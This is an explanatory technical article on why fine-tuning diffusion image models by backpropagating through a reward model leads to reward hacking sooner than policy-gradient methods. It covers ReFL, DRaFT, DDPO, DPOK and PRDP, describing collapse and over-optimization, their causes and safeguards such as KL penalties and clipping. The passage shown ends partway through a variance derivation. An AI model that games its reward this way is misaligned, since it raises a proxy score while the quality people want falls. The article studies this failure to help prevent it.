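# Why backpropagating through a reward model leads to reward hacking sooner than policy-gradient fine-tuning in diffusion models

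## Diffusion models, reward models and reward hacking

Reward fine-tuning adjusts a pretrained image generator, the base model, so that its images get higher scores from a second neural network, the reward model. The reward model scores an image, often together with its text prompt, as a stand-in for human judgement. There are two main ways to fine-tune diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, in this way. Reward backpropagation computes how the score would change with each part of the image and carries that derivative back through the generator to update its weights. ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp, all published in 2023, use this method. Policy-gradient fine-tuning samples images, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more probable, using only the scores and not their derivatives. DDPO and DPOK, also from 2023, are its best-known forms.

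Reward backpropagation raises the score in far fewer steps than policy-gradient fine-tuning. It also has a reputation for sooner producing images that score well but look bad. In their survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024) write that it is more sample-efficient than policy gradients but carries "a risk of over-optimization".

### From noise to image

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. During training, a network $\epsilon_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ learns to predict the Gaussian noise added to real images in varying amounts. To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise $x_T$ and applies the network repeatedly, removing some of the noise each time, until it reaches a clean image $x_0$. The network receives the prompt $c$ at every step. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues,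 2023), which introduced DRaFT, used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 such steps.

A single step works as follows. The model treats the current state $x_t$ as a mixture $\alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$ of clean image and noise, where the schedule fixes $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ in advance. Subtracting the predicted noise gives an estimate of the clean image:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)}{\alpha_t}$$

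The sampler then puts back slightly less noise than it took out:

$$x_{t-1} = \alpha_{t-1}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sigma_{t-1}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)$$

Stable Diffusion denoises a compressed representation of the image, called the latent, and a separate decoder turns the final latent into pixels. Backpropagation from the reward score therefore passes through the reward model and the decoder before it reaches the denoising steps.

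The update above is the DDIM sampler, and it contains no random term. Once the starting noise is fixed, the same weights and prompt always give the same image. A stochastic sampler (DDPM, or "ancestral", sampling) adds fresh noise at each step. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, write each step as a draw from a Gaussian distribution, which amounts to

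$$x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta(x_t, c, t) + s_t z_t, \qquad z_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

where the network determines the mean $\mu_\theta$ and $s_t$ sets the amount of new noise. One starting point can now lead to many images, and every step has a probability that a formula gives exactly. Policy-gradient methods need that probability, because it is the quantity they raise for high-scoring images. Reward backpropagation can use either sampler, since the chain remains differentiable if one treats each $z_t$ as a constant. Clark and colleagues used DDIM and got similar results with ancestral sampling.

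Stable Diffusion 1.4 has roughly 0.9 billion weights, and training all of them takes a lot of memory. Most of the experiments therefore use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Where a layer of the base model computes $h = W_0 x$, the adapted layer computes

$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

and only the thin matrices $B$ and $A$ change. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, $W_0$ has a million entries, while $B$ and $A$ together have 16,000 at an inner dimension of 8, the value that Clark and colleagues chose for their smaller runs. The addition is separate from the base model, so a user can multiply $BA$ by a number between 0 and 1 after training and get a model partway between the base model and the fine-tuned one.

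### The reward models

Four reward models recur in the experiments. The simplest is the LAION aesthetic predictor, which *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes as a linear model on top of CLIP, an OpenAI network that maps images and captions into a shared vector space. It predicts how much people would say they like an image, on a scale from 1 to 10, without taking the prompt as input. Its second version, the one usually used in fine-tuning work, was trained on 176,000 ratings of AI-generated images, 15,000 rated logos and 250,000 rated photographs. Papers differ on the total because some count only part of this data. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which introduced DDPO, gives 176,000 ratings, while *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) gives more than 400,000. The LAION team also tried deeper networks, which had slightly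 lower prediction error, but kept the linear model because they preferred its rankings. The first Stable Diffusion models were trained on images that this predictor had scored 5 or higher, so the base model already tended towards images the predictor favours before any reward fine-tuning.

The other three learned from choices between images made for the same prompt. Training adjusts the reward $r$ so that the probability of a person choosing image $x^w$ over image $x^l$ comes out as

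$$P(x^w \succ x^l \mid c) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-[\,r(x^w, c) - r(x^l, c)\,]\right)}$$

The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so a score from one of these models has little meaning alone, and scores from different models are not comparable.

*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu et al., 2023) uses trained annotators' rankings of images for 8,878 prompts written by real users. *Human Preference Score v2* (HPSv2; Wu, Hao et al., 2023) uses preferences from 57 contractors. Its images come from nine generators plus real photographs, because earlier datasets came mostly from Stable Diffusion and its variants. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak et al., 2023) collected preferences through a web application in which people wrote their own prompts and picked the better of two images or declared a tie. Its reward model, PickScore, was trained on the choices of 4,375 users.

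| Reward model | Human judgements in training | Network | Takes the prompt | Score | Accuracy on the HPSv2 test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | about 440,000 rated images | linear layer on CLIP ViT-L | no | 1 to 10 | 76.8% |
| ImageReward | 136,892 comparisons | BLIP | yes | no fixed scale; Stable Diffusion 1.4 averages 0.13 | 74.0% |
| HPSv2 | 798,090 choices in the full dataset | CLIP ViT-H | yes | image–text similarity × 100; Stable Diffusion 1.4 averages about 27 | 83.3% |
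| PickScore | 583,747 comparisons | CLIP ViT-H | yes | image–text similarity × a learned constant | 79.8% |

The accuracy figures come from Wu and colleagues, and they favour HPSv2 because its training settings were tuned on the same test set. Two people agree on 78.1% of the pairs in that set. Accuracy varies with the data and the prompt. On the Pick-a-Pic test set, Kirstain and colleagues measured 70.5% for PickScore, 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for the aesthetic predictor, which is the same as random guessing under their rule for ties. *DPOK* (2023) reports that ImageReward matched human labels on 86% of pairs for prompts about colour and on 65% for complex prompts by real users. Newer models now exist, including *HPSv3* (2025), a successor to HPSv2, but researchers still use the Pick-a-Pic data.

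All four are differentiable networks, so anyone who can run one on an image can also compute its reward gradient, the derivative of the score with respect to the image. With PickScore as the reward, a reward backpropagation method uses this gradient, while a policy-gradient method uses only the score. Since both methods can optimize the same reward function, any difference in how soon they lead to reward hacking must come from how they optimize it.

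### What counts as reward hacking

A learned reward can be split into the thing it is meant to measure and a remainder:

$$r(x, c) = u(x, c) + e(x, c)$$

Here $u$ is people's average opinion of image $x$ for prompt $c$, in the units of the score, and $e$ is the reward model's error. Fine-tuning raises $r$, and the increase can come from either term. In reward hacking, $r$ rises without a matching rise in $u$, which may even fall.

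A reward model's errors are present before optimization starts. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, ran the LAION aesthetic predictor on about 330,000 images of art. In the WikiArt collection, 208 of 214 paintings by Edouard Cortes scored 6.5 or higher, compared with one of 762 works by Pablo Picasso, and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. Gaps this large are unlikely to reflect average human preference. Fine-tuning on this predictor increases the reward by moving images towards realistic scenes and away from abstraction, whatever the user wanted.

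Optimization makes matters worse because it leads away from the images used to train and test the reward model. Uehara and colleagues point out that a learned reward can be high outside its training data even where the true reward is low. For example, Wu and colleagues benchmarked twenty generators on HPSv2, and their average scores were between about 23 and 28 in every style. After fine-tuning on HPSv2, Clark and colleagues' best model averaged 35.4. An accuracy of 83% on ordinary images is weak evidence about $e$ at scores so far above those of ordinary generators.

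The term $u$ poses its own difficulty because people disagree. Xu and colleagues found that pairs of their annotators agreed on 65.3% of comparisons, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits separate rewards to 631 Pick-a-Pic users on the premise that their tastes differ. A small drop in $u$ is therefore hard to establish, and reward hacking is clear only when nearly anyone would notice the damage.

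### The collapse on 45 animal prompts

In one such case, from the DRaFT paper, Clark and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 to raise the LAION aesthetic score on 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal, taken from the DDPO experiments. The runs were small. They used LoRA with an inner dimension of 8, four images per batch and 2,000 training steps, and took about an hour and a half on four Google TPU chips. At first the images improved. As training went on, the score kept rising, but the images grew more alike until they were all very similar. In this end state, called collapse, the prompt and starting noise hardly affect the image.

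Clark and colleagues class this collapse as reward hacking and attribute it to deficiencies in the reward. Errors in the reward are probably only part of the cause. The training objective is the average score over prompts and noise samples, which a model maximizes by producing its single best-scoring image every time. The aesthetic predictor does not take the prompt as input, so that image can be the same for a cat and a horse. People also value variety across images, which a reward model that scores one image at a time cannot measure. Training on a reward with no error on single images could therefore still lead to something like collapse.

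The results of two attempted fixes are consistent with this interpretation. Clark and colleagues randomly switched off up to 95% of the units in the aesthetic classifier during training, which should have hurt any solution that relied on a few fragile features, but the diffusion model still collapsed. They then added a reward for dissimilarity between images in the same batch, which increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score and made the images overly stylized.

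Reward models that take the prompt as input have related problems. The DRaFT models that Clark and colleagues trained on HPSv2 or PickScore lost diversity and photorealism. A model trained on a weighted sum of HPSv2, PickScore and the aesthetic score sometimes drew richly detailed pictures when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

The animal runs show that reward backpropagation can end in collapse, but not why it gets there in fewer steps than a policy gradient. It may pass through the same good and bad stages in less time, since Clark and colleagues report that it increases this reward more than 200 times faster than DDPO. If speed is the only difference, stopping a reward backpropagation run early gives a model as good as a policy gradient would have reached at the same score, with much less computation. Alternatively, reward backpropagation may move the model in a worse direction,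 so that at any given score more of the gain is $e$ and less of it is $u$. In that case, even an early checkpoint is worse than a policy-gradient model with the same score, and comparing scores will not reveal the difference.

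## How each method turns a reward into a weight update

Reward backpropagation and policy gradients maximize the same quantity, the average reward of the images that the model generates:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x_0, c)\,\right]$$

Here $x_0$ is the sampler's output for prompt $c$ with weights $\theta$, and the average is over the training prompts and all the random noise in sampling. Both families also begin a training step in the same way, by drawing some prompts, generating images for them and scoring the images with the reward model. They differ in what they do with the scores.

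### Differentiating the score through the image

The simplest case is DRaFT-1, in which the reward gradient passes through only the last denoising step. The sampler runs 49 of its 50 steps as usual and arrives at $x_1$, a nearly clean latent. At the last step, the clean-image estimate $\hat{x}_0$ is itself the final latent $x_0$. The decoder turns $x_0$ into an image $I$, and the reward model scores it. With $x_1$ held constant, the chain rule gives

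$$\nabla_\theta r = -\frac{\sigma_1}{\alpha_1}\;\frac{\partial r}{\partial I}\;\frac{\partial I}{\partial x_0}\;\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(x_1, c, 1)}{\partial \theta}$$

The factor $\partial r/\partial I$ is the reward gradient at the image. For a 512 × 512 colour image it has 786,432 components, one for each colour value of each pixel, and each is the change in score per unit change in that value. The next factor converts this gradient into changes to the latent that would raise the score, and the last converts those into changes to the weights that would shift the predicted noise accordingly. The optimizer changes only the LoRA matrices, while the reward model and the decoder stay frozen. After the update, the model would turn the same $x_1$ into a slightly different image with a slightly higher score.

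If the gradient covers more steps, $x_1$ is no longer a constant, because earlier uses of the same weights produced it. Each of the last $K$ steps then contributes a term:

$$\nabla_\theta r = \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_{t-1}}\;\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial \theta}$$

The factor $\partial x_{t-1}/\partial\theta$ is the direct effect of the weights within step $t$, and $\partial x_0/\partial x_{t-1}$ carries that effect through the remaining steps to the final latent. The second factor is itself a product with one term for each remaining step, and Clark and colleagues found that gradients can explode when the chain of steps is long.

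### One algorithm, several places to stop

Clark and colleagues put DRaFT, its variants and ReFL into a single algorithm. Its key element is the stop-gradient, an operation that returns its input unchanged but has a derivative of zero, so that backpropagation ends there. One training step looks like this:

1. Draw a prompt $c$ and starting noise $x_T$, and choose a step $t^*$ at which the gradient will stop.
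2. Denoise as usual until the latent $x_{t^*}$, and apply the stop-gradient to it.
3. Denoise from $x_{t^*}$ to the final latent $x_0$, this time keeping track of derivatives.
4. Decode and score the image, compute $\nabla_\theta r$ and change the weights in the direction that raises the score.

(The printed pseudocode subtracts the gradient in the last step, which would lower the score, but the text of the paper specifies gradient ascent.)

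Plain DRaFT sets $t^* = T$, so the gradient covers all 50 steps. DRaFT-K sets $t^* = K$ and covers only the last $K$. Even with truncation, the update can affect every step, because they all use the same weights. A DRaFT-1 update computed at the last step may therefore also change how the model lays out the image at the start, and the gradient doesn't measure whether that change helps.

ReFL differs from DRaFT-K in step 3. It picks $t^*$ at random from the late part of the schedule, computes the clean-image estimate $\hat{x}_0$ from $x_{t^*}$ in one jump, and scores this estimate instead of a finished image. The gradient passes through one call to the network, as in DRaFT-1. Xu and colleagues chose the range by scoring such estimates with ImageReward throughout 40-step sampling runs. In the first 15 steps, every estimate scored low. Better images began to stand out between steps 15 and 30,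 and after step 30 the scores generally separated good results from bad ones. ReFL therefore draws $t^*$ from the last ten steps.

Xu and colleagues report that training on the last step alone is very unstable and gives bad results, while Clark and colleagues found that it gave the best reward for the amount of computation used. In the unified algorithm, ReFL restricted to the last step is identical to DRaFT-1, so the disagreement must come from another difference in the set-ups, such as the reward model, the form of the loss or the use of LoRA.

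ReFL also includes a second kind of training that the unified algorithm leaves out. Before each reward update, the model takes an ordinary pretraining update on real images with captions, learning to predict the noise added to them. Half of every batch of 128 examples serves this purpose, and the images come from a subset of 625,000 that Xu and colleagues selected by aesthetic score. The reward loss itself is

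$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} = \lambda\,\phi(r(\hat{x}_0, c))$$

where $\phi$ is a ReLU-based function that converts the score into a loss and $\lambda = 0.001$ keeps its weight small. Xu and colleagues added both measures to prevent rapid overfitting to the reward model. In their human evaluation on real users' prompts, raters preferred the fine-tuned model to Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 58.8% of comparisons.

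DRaFT-LV starts from the observation that sampling takes 50 network calls, of which DRaFT-1 uses only one for learning. Once the image is finished, DRaFT-LV adds a little fresh noise to it,

$$x_1' = \alpha_1 x_0 + \sigma_1 \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

then denoises $x_1'$ in one step, scores the result and adds its gradient to the one already computed. A stop-gradient on $x_0$ keeps the derivative within the new step. The method repeats this $n$ times, and the sum over several noise samples is less erratic than a single gradient (LV stands for "low variance"). With $n = 2$, Clark and colleagues measured roughly twice the training efficiency of DRaFT-1 for about 10% more computation. They put the advantage over ReFL at a factor of about two as well.

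Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) introduced AlignProp in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*. For each update, AlignProp draws a new truncation length $K$ uniformly between 0 and 50. They had first backpropagated through all 50 steps every time, and the model collapsed within two training epochs. Drawing $K$ at random includes the early steps in some updates, which a fixed, smaller $K$ would never do.

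AlignProp does not include all steps equally, however. The last step contributes to nearly every update, the 25th from the end to about half of them, and the first to almost none. An unbiased estimate of the full gradient would compensate by multiplying the rarer terms by a larger factor, but AlignProp's formula has no such factor. On average, it therefore follows a version of the full gradient that gives earlier steps less weight. This may be partly why AlignProp is more stable than full backpropagation, since the down-weighted terms pass through the longest products of derivatives.

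### Fitting 50 denoising steps into memory

To differentiate a layer of a network, backpropagation needs the values that entered the layer during the forward pass. Software normally keeps these values, the activations, in memory until the backward pass has used them. Backpropagating a reward through 50 steps would mean keeping the activations from 50 passes through the denoising network in memory at once. Ordinary training of Stable Diffusion takes about 20 GB of GPU memory for one image at a time, from which Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that 50 chained steps would take about 1 TB, far more than any single GPU has.

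Two changes make this feasible. LoRA reduces the number of trainable weights from about 800 million to 800,000. Prabhudesai and colleagues report that this halves memory use, which leaves about 500 GB. Gradient checkpointing reduces this to about 15 GB by storing only a few intermediate results and recomputing the rest when the backward pass needs them. DRaFT stores the latent at the start of each denoising step. The backward pass begins at the last step, reruns the network on the stored $x_1$ to recover the activations, differentiates that step, discards the activations and moves on to $x_2$. Memory therefore holds the activations of only one step at a time, plus 50 small latents.

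Checkpointing requires extra computation. Full DRaFT runs the network forward 50 times to make the image and another 50 times during the backward pass. Prabhudesai and colleagues report that the computation per training step roughly doubles for AlignProp. DRaFT-1 avoids this extra computation because the activations from one denoising step fit in memory without checkpointing.

### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

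Policy gradients come from reinforcement learning, where an agent makes a sequence of decisions and receives rewards. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* applies them to diffusion models by treating each denoising step as a decision. The decision at step $t$ is the next latent $x_{t-1}$, which the stochastic sampler draws from a Gaussian distribution that depends on the prompt, the step number and the current latent $x_t$. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it equals the score of the finished image.

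The benefit of this view is that it makes the probabilities computable. No formula gives the probability that a diffusion model generates a particular image, because many different denoising paths could lead to it. The probability of one whole path $\tau = (x_T, \ldots, x_0)$ is easy to write down:

$$p_\theta(\tau \mid c) = p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$$

The average reward is the integral of $r(x_0, c)\,p_\theta(\tau \mid c)$ over all paths. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$, its derivative is

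$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x_0, c)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\right]$$

This is the score-function estimator, also called REINFORCE. The starting noise adds no term to the gradient because its distribution does not depend on the weights. The reward is not differentiated because the weights affect which images are generated but not the reward a given image receives.

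For a Gaussian step $x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta + s_t z_t$, each term in the sum has a simple form:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = \frac{1}{s_t}\;z_t^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mu_\theta(x_t, c, t)}{\partial \theta}$$

The vector $z_t$ is the random noise that the sampler added at that step. If the image scored well, the update moves the model's mean towards $z_t$, which makes the step it took by chance more likely. A negative reward moves the mean away from $z_t$. The formula also rules out plain DDIM sampling, where $s_t = 0$ and there is no random choice to reinforce.

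Because the reward model supplies only a number, it can be any program that scores an image. The DDPO experiments used the size of the image file after JPEG compression as one reward. For another, the vision-language model LLaVA described each image, and a text-similarity measure compared the description with the prompt. Reward backpropagation could use such rewards only through a differentiable approximation.

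The policy gradient also needs less memory, because each term of the sum treats $x_t$ and $x_{t-1}$ as fixed data, so the program can process the steps one at a time and add up the results. *DPOK* argues for a policy gradient partly on the grounds that backpropagating through the whole sampling path would take too much memory and might be numerically unstable. DRaFT and AlignProp addressed the memory problem later that year.

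### The two gradients agree on average

The families look very different, but in an idealized case they estimate the same thing. Take a single step $x = \mu_\theta + s z$ and a reward that is a smooth function of $x$. Reward backpropagation multiplies $\partial\mu_\theta/\partial\theta$ by the slope of the reward, $\nabla r(x)$. The policy gradient multiplies it by $r(x)\,z/s$. Integration by parts over the Gaussian noise shows that the averages are equal:

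$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x)\,\frac{z}{s}\,\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\nabla r(x)\,\right]$$

The same holds for a whole chain of steps if both methods use the same stochastic sampler and reward backpropagation runs through every step. Both methods then give unbiased estimates of $\nabla_\theta J$ and differ only in the variance of those estimates.

If reward backpropagation moves the model in a worse average direction, the cause must be a departure from the idealized case. The published methods depart from it in several ways. DRaFT-K and ReFL leave most sampling steps out of the gradient, and DRaFT normally samples with DDIM, which adds no noise during sampling. The policy-gradient methods rescale the reward, limit the size of updates or penalize distance from the base model. The scatter in the gradient estimates may also contribute to a difference in reward hacking, because an optimizer that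 makes many small, noisy updates can produce a different model from one that makes a few precise updates.

### DDPO: reusing samples and normalizing rewards

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* tested two versions of DDPO. The basic one, DDPO-SF, uses the score-function estimator unmodified. It generates 256 images, adds up their gradients and updates the weights once. It then discards the images, because the estimator is valid only for images generated with the current weights.

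DDPO-IS relaxes this assumption through importance sampling. It splits the 256 images into four groups of 64 and updates the weights after each group. From the second update on, the images come from slightly outdated weights $\theta_{\text{old}}$, and the method corrects for this with the ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}$$

A ratio of 1.5 would mean that the new weights make this step 50% more probable than the old ones did. The correction becomes inaccurate when the two sets of weights are far apart, so DDPO-IS borrows a safeguard called clipping from PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. It maximizes

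$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min\left(\rho_t A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\right)$$

where $A$ is a normalized version of the reward. When $A$ is positive and $\rho_t$ has already risen above $1 + \varepsilon$, the expression stops growing and the gradient for that step is zero. The same happens when $A$ is negative and $\rho_t$ has fallen below $1 - \varepsilon$. DDPO needed a far smaller $\varepsilon$ than is common in reinforcement learning: 0.0001, so a step's probability can change by only about 0.01% before its gradient vanishes.

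Clipping compares the new weights with those that generated the current batch, and the new weights then generate the next batch. It therefore limits how far the model moves in each round, but not how far it can drift from the base model over hundreds of rounds. This slows reward hacking without restricting where training ends up.

The normalized reward $A$ measures how good an image is compared with other images for the same prompt. DDPO keeps a running mean $m_c$ and standard deviation $d_c$ of the scores for each prompt and computes

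$$A = \frac{r(x_0, c) - m_c}{d_c}$$

Suppose that pictures of horses usually score 7 and pictures of spiders usually score 5. Without normalization, the update would reinforce a poor horse picture that scores 6.5 more strongly than a good spider picture that scores 5.5. Normalization gives the horse picture a negative $A$ and the spider picture a positive one. Subtracting the mean also makes the gradient less noisy without changing its average direction.

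The experiments also had to account for classifier-free guidance, a technique that Stable Diffusion relies on for good images. At every step, the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) + (1-w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$$

DDPO used $w = 5$ and trained the combined prediction $\tilde\epsilon$. In a related method that repeatedly fine-tunes on the model's own best images, training only the prompt-conditioned prediction made the results deteriorate after the first round. The suggested explanation is that the guidance strength is no longer well tuned each time the weights change.

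DDPO has no penalty for moving away from the base model. The sample images in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* come from hand-picked checkpoints, the last ones before the images began to deteriorate. The paper cites Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), who suggest that existing penalties may have no more effect than stopping early.

### DPOK: a penalty for leaving the base model

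DPOK uses the same estimator and the same clipping range as DDPO but adds a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Ideally, the penalty would compare the images of the fine-tuned model with those of the base model. That calculation needs the probability of a finished image, for which no formula exists. DPOK instead adds up the divergences at the individual denoising steps, and this sum is never smaller than the divergence between the final images. For two Gaussians with the same variance, the divergence is a squared distance between means, so the objective becomes

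$$\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha\,r(x_0, c) - \beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\lVert\mu_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \mu_{\text{base}}(x_t, c, t)\rVert^2}{2 s_t^2}\right]$$

The penalty grows as the fine-tuned model's denoising step from a given noisy latent differs more from the base model's. DPOK used $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 0.01$ in its main experiments. To save computation, it omits the part of the exact gradient that describes how a change at one step leads the model to latents with larger penalties later.

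Uehara and colleagues derive what a penalty on the final images does in the long run. If $\eta$ is its weight relative to the reward, the best possible model generates images with probability

$$p^*(x_0 \mid c) \propto p_{\text{base}}(x_0 \mid c)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x_0, c)}{\eta}\right)$$

The optimum is then a distribution that depends on both the reward and the base model's probabilities, rather than a single best-scoring image. An image that the base model produces a thousand times less often than another must score $\eta\ln 1000$, or about $6.9\eta$, higher to become equally likely. So if the base model rarely produces an image that exploits an error in the reward model, that image stays rare unless its score is very high. A small $\eta$ offers little protection, because a small gain in score can then outweigh a large difference in probability.

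DPOK can replace the running average for each prompt with a separate network that predicts the final reward from the prompt and the current latent, and subtract this prediction from the reward. On the prompt "A dog on the moon", this raised the final ImageReward score from 0.86 to 1.51. Most of the experiments fine-tuned a separate model for each prompt with 20,000 generated images. DPOK also trained on 183 prompts at once, using 50,000 images and a tenth of the KL weight. The average ImageReward score rose from 0.13 to 0.58, and the aesthetic score, which was not part of the reward, stayed about the same.

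There is little direct evidence for the KL penalty in DPOK. One comparison, on the prompt "A green colored rabbit", showed over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes without the penalty and better images with it. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* later ran DDPO on DPOK's four main prompts without any KL penalty and reported better scores than DPOK had. However, for "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to drop within 25,000 reward queries while training continued to optimize ImageReward. The penalty was evidently unnecessary for short runs on these prompts, but longer runs are more likely to need it.

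### What happens with 100,000 prompts

DDPO was developed on at most 398 prompts. *PRDP* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested it on more than 100,000 prompts from the HPSv2 training data, with 1,000 rounds of 512 images each. Many of the images had little to do with the prompt, and some were pure noise. With HPSv2 as the reward, training lowered even the average reward on training prompts, from 26.9 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 24.6.

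Deng and colleagues attribute the failure to reward normalization. Each prompt came up only about five times during the run, too rarely for a reliable estimate of its mean score. DDPO then falls back on the average over all the prompts in the batch, so it again measures easy and hard prompts, such as the horse and the spider, against the same average. To test this explanation, they switched off per-prompt normalization in a run with 45 animal prompts, where DDPO normally works, and that run also became unstable.

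The experiment supports this explanation by showing that removing normalization is enough to destabilize DDPO, but it doesn't show that restoring normalization would have stabilized the large run. One could restore it by generating several images for each prompt in the same round and comparing them with each other. PRDP, Deng and colleagues' proposed alternative, generates images this way, with 64 prompts and eight images for each, which may explain part of its advantage over DDPO.

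PRDP replaces the policy gradient with a prediction task. At the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, the log-ratio between the fine-tuned and base probabilities of a denoising path equals $r/\eta$ minus an unknown constant for the prompt. The constant cancels if one compares two paths $\tau_a$ and $\tau_b$ for the same prompt, so PRDP trains the model to minimize

$$\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(\tau_a \mid c)}{p_{\text{base}}(\tau_a \mid c)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(\tau_b \mid c)}{p_{\text{base}}(\tau_b \mid c)} - \frac{r_a - r_b}{\eta}\right]^2$$

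On the large prompt set, PRDP raised the average HPSv2 score to 31.8 and remained stable. With 45 prompts, it scored 34.7, only slightly above DDPO's 34.0. Without clipping, both methods became unstable even in the small runs.

Reward backpropagation does not need this kind of normalization. If one prompt's images all score two points higher than another's, the difference is a constant, and its derivative with respect to the image is zero. The update depends only on how the score changes when an image changes slightly. This helps explain how Clark and colleagues could train DRaFT on hundreds of thousands of prompts in 2023, while DDPO broke down at a similar scale.

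Deng and colleagues also provide a better test of the KL penalty than DPOK's single rabbit prompt. They trained on the LAION aesthetic score for 250 rounds, or 128,000 reward queries, using 45 animal names as prompts. DDPO collapsed, and so did PRDP with a KL weight of 0.1. With a weight of 10, PRDP improved the aesthetic score considerably and still generated the right animals. Scores from HPSv2 and PickScore, which it had not trained on, confirmed that the images matched their prompts. A policy gradient without a penalty can therefore collapse as DRaFT does, and a penalty prevents this only if it is strong enough.

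### Policy gradients for flow-matching models

Many newer image generators use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity that carries noise towards an image. The usual sampler follows this velocity without adding noise, so its steps, like DDIM's, have no probabilities to raise or lower. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, both from 2025, add noise at each step and adjust the velocity to keep the distribution of latents at every noise level the same. They generate a group of images for each prompt, normalize each score by its group's mean and standard deviation, and apply a clipped update like DDPO's. Each image is therefore compared with others from the same prompt, even if that prompt appears only once in training.

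### The methods compared

Safeguards against reward hacking can be chosen separately from the way the gradient is computed. One can add a KL penalty to reward backpropagation, and DDPO works without one. DRaFT and DPOK differ in both the safeguards and the gradient computation, so a difference in reward hacking between them could come from either. Comparing DRaFT with DDPO is closer to a fair test, although DDPO still has clipping and a different sampler. The table lists each method as its original paper describes it.

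| Method | Needed from the reward | Sampler in training | Steps the gradient covers | Built-in brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | derivative | 40-step schedule, ended early by a jump to the clean image | one, chosen at random from the last 10 | pretraining loss on real images; small weight on the reward loss |
| DRaFT | derivative | DDIM, 50 steps | all | none |
| DRaFT-K | derivative | DDIM, 50 steps | last $K$ | none apart from truncation |
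| DRaFT-LV | derivative | DDIM, 50 steps | last one, repeated on $n$ re-noised copies | none apart from truncation |
| AlignProp | derivative | DDIM, 50 steps | last $K$, with $K$ random between 0 and 50 | random truncation |
| DDPO | score | stochastic, 50 steps | all | clipping (DDPO-IS only) |
| DPOK | score | stochastic (DDPM) | all | KL penalty; clipping |
| PRDP | scores of several images per prompt | stochastic (DDPM), 50 steps | all | KL penalty; clipping |
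| Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO | scores of a group of images per prompt | flow sampler with added noise | all or a selection | clipping; KL penalty in Flow-GRPO |

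## Why reward gradients raise the score in fewer steps

A reward model scores an image with a single number. A backward pass through the same network takes roughly two to three times as much compute as scoring and gives a derivative for every number in the latent. A policy gradient must recover the same information from scores alone, by adding random noise during sampling and checking which noise went with high scores. In the idealized case, the two methods' gradient estimates agree on average, so the policy gradient is slower there because its estimates vary around that average.

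### A linear reward in 16,384 dimensions

A simplified case with one denoising step, $x = m + s z$, and a linear reward, $r(x) = g \cdot x$, shows how large the scatter is. Here $z$ is standard Gaussian noise in $d$ dimensions, and $g$ is the reward's gradient, which points in the direction in which the reward rises fastest. Stable Diffusion 1.4 represents a 512 × 512 image as a latent of 4 × 64 × 64 numbers, so $d = 16{,}384$.

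The reward gradient is $\nabla r(x) = g$ for every $x$. A single image gives the exact answer.

The score-function estimator multiplies the score by $z/s$. Subtracting a constant baseline from the score leaves the average unchanged, and the best constant is the mean score, $g \cdot m$. The estimate from one image is then

$$\hat g = (r(x) - g \cdot m)\,\frac{z}{s} = (g \cdot z)\,z$$

To find its variance, rotate the axes so that $g$ lies along the first one. The estimate becomes

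$$\hat g = \lVert g \rVert\, z_1\,(z_1, z_2, \ldots, z_d)$$

The first component, $\lVert g \rVert z_1^2$, has mean $\lVert g \rVert$ and variance $2\lVert g \rVert^2$. Each of the other $d-1$ components has mean zero and variance $\lVert g \rVert^2$. The estimator is therefore right on average, but its total variance is

$$2\lVert g \rVert^2 + (d-1)\lVert g \rVert^2 = (d+1)\,\lVert g \rVert^2$$

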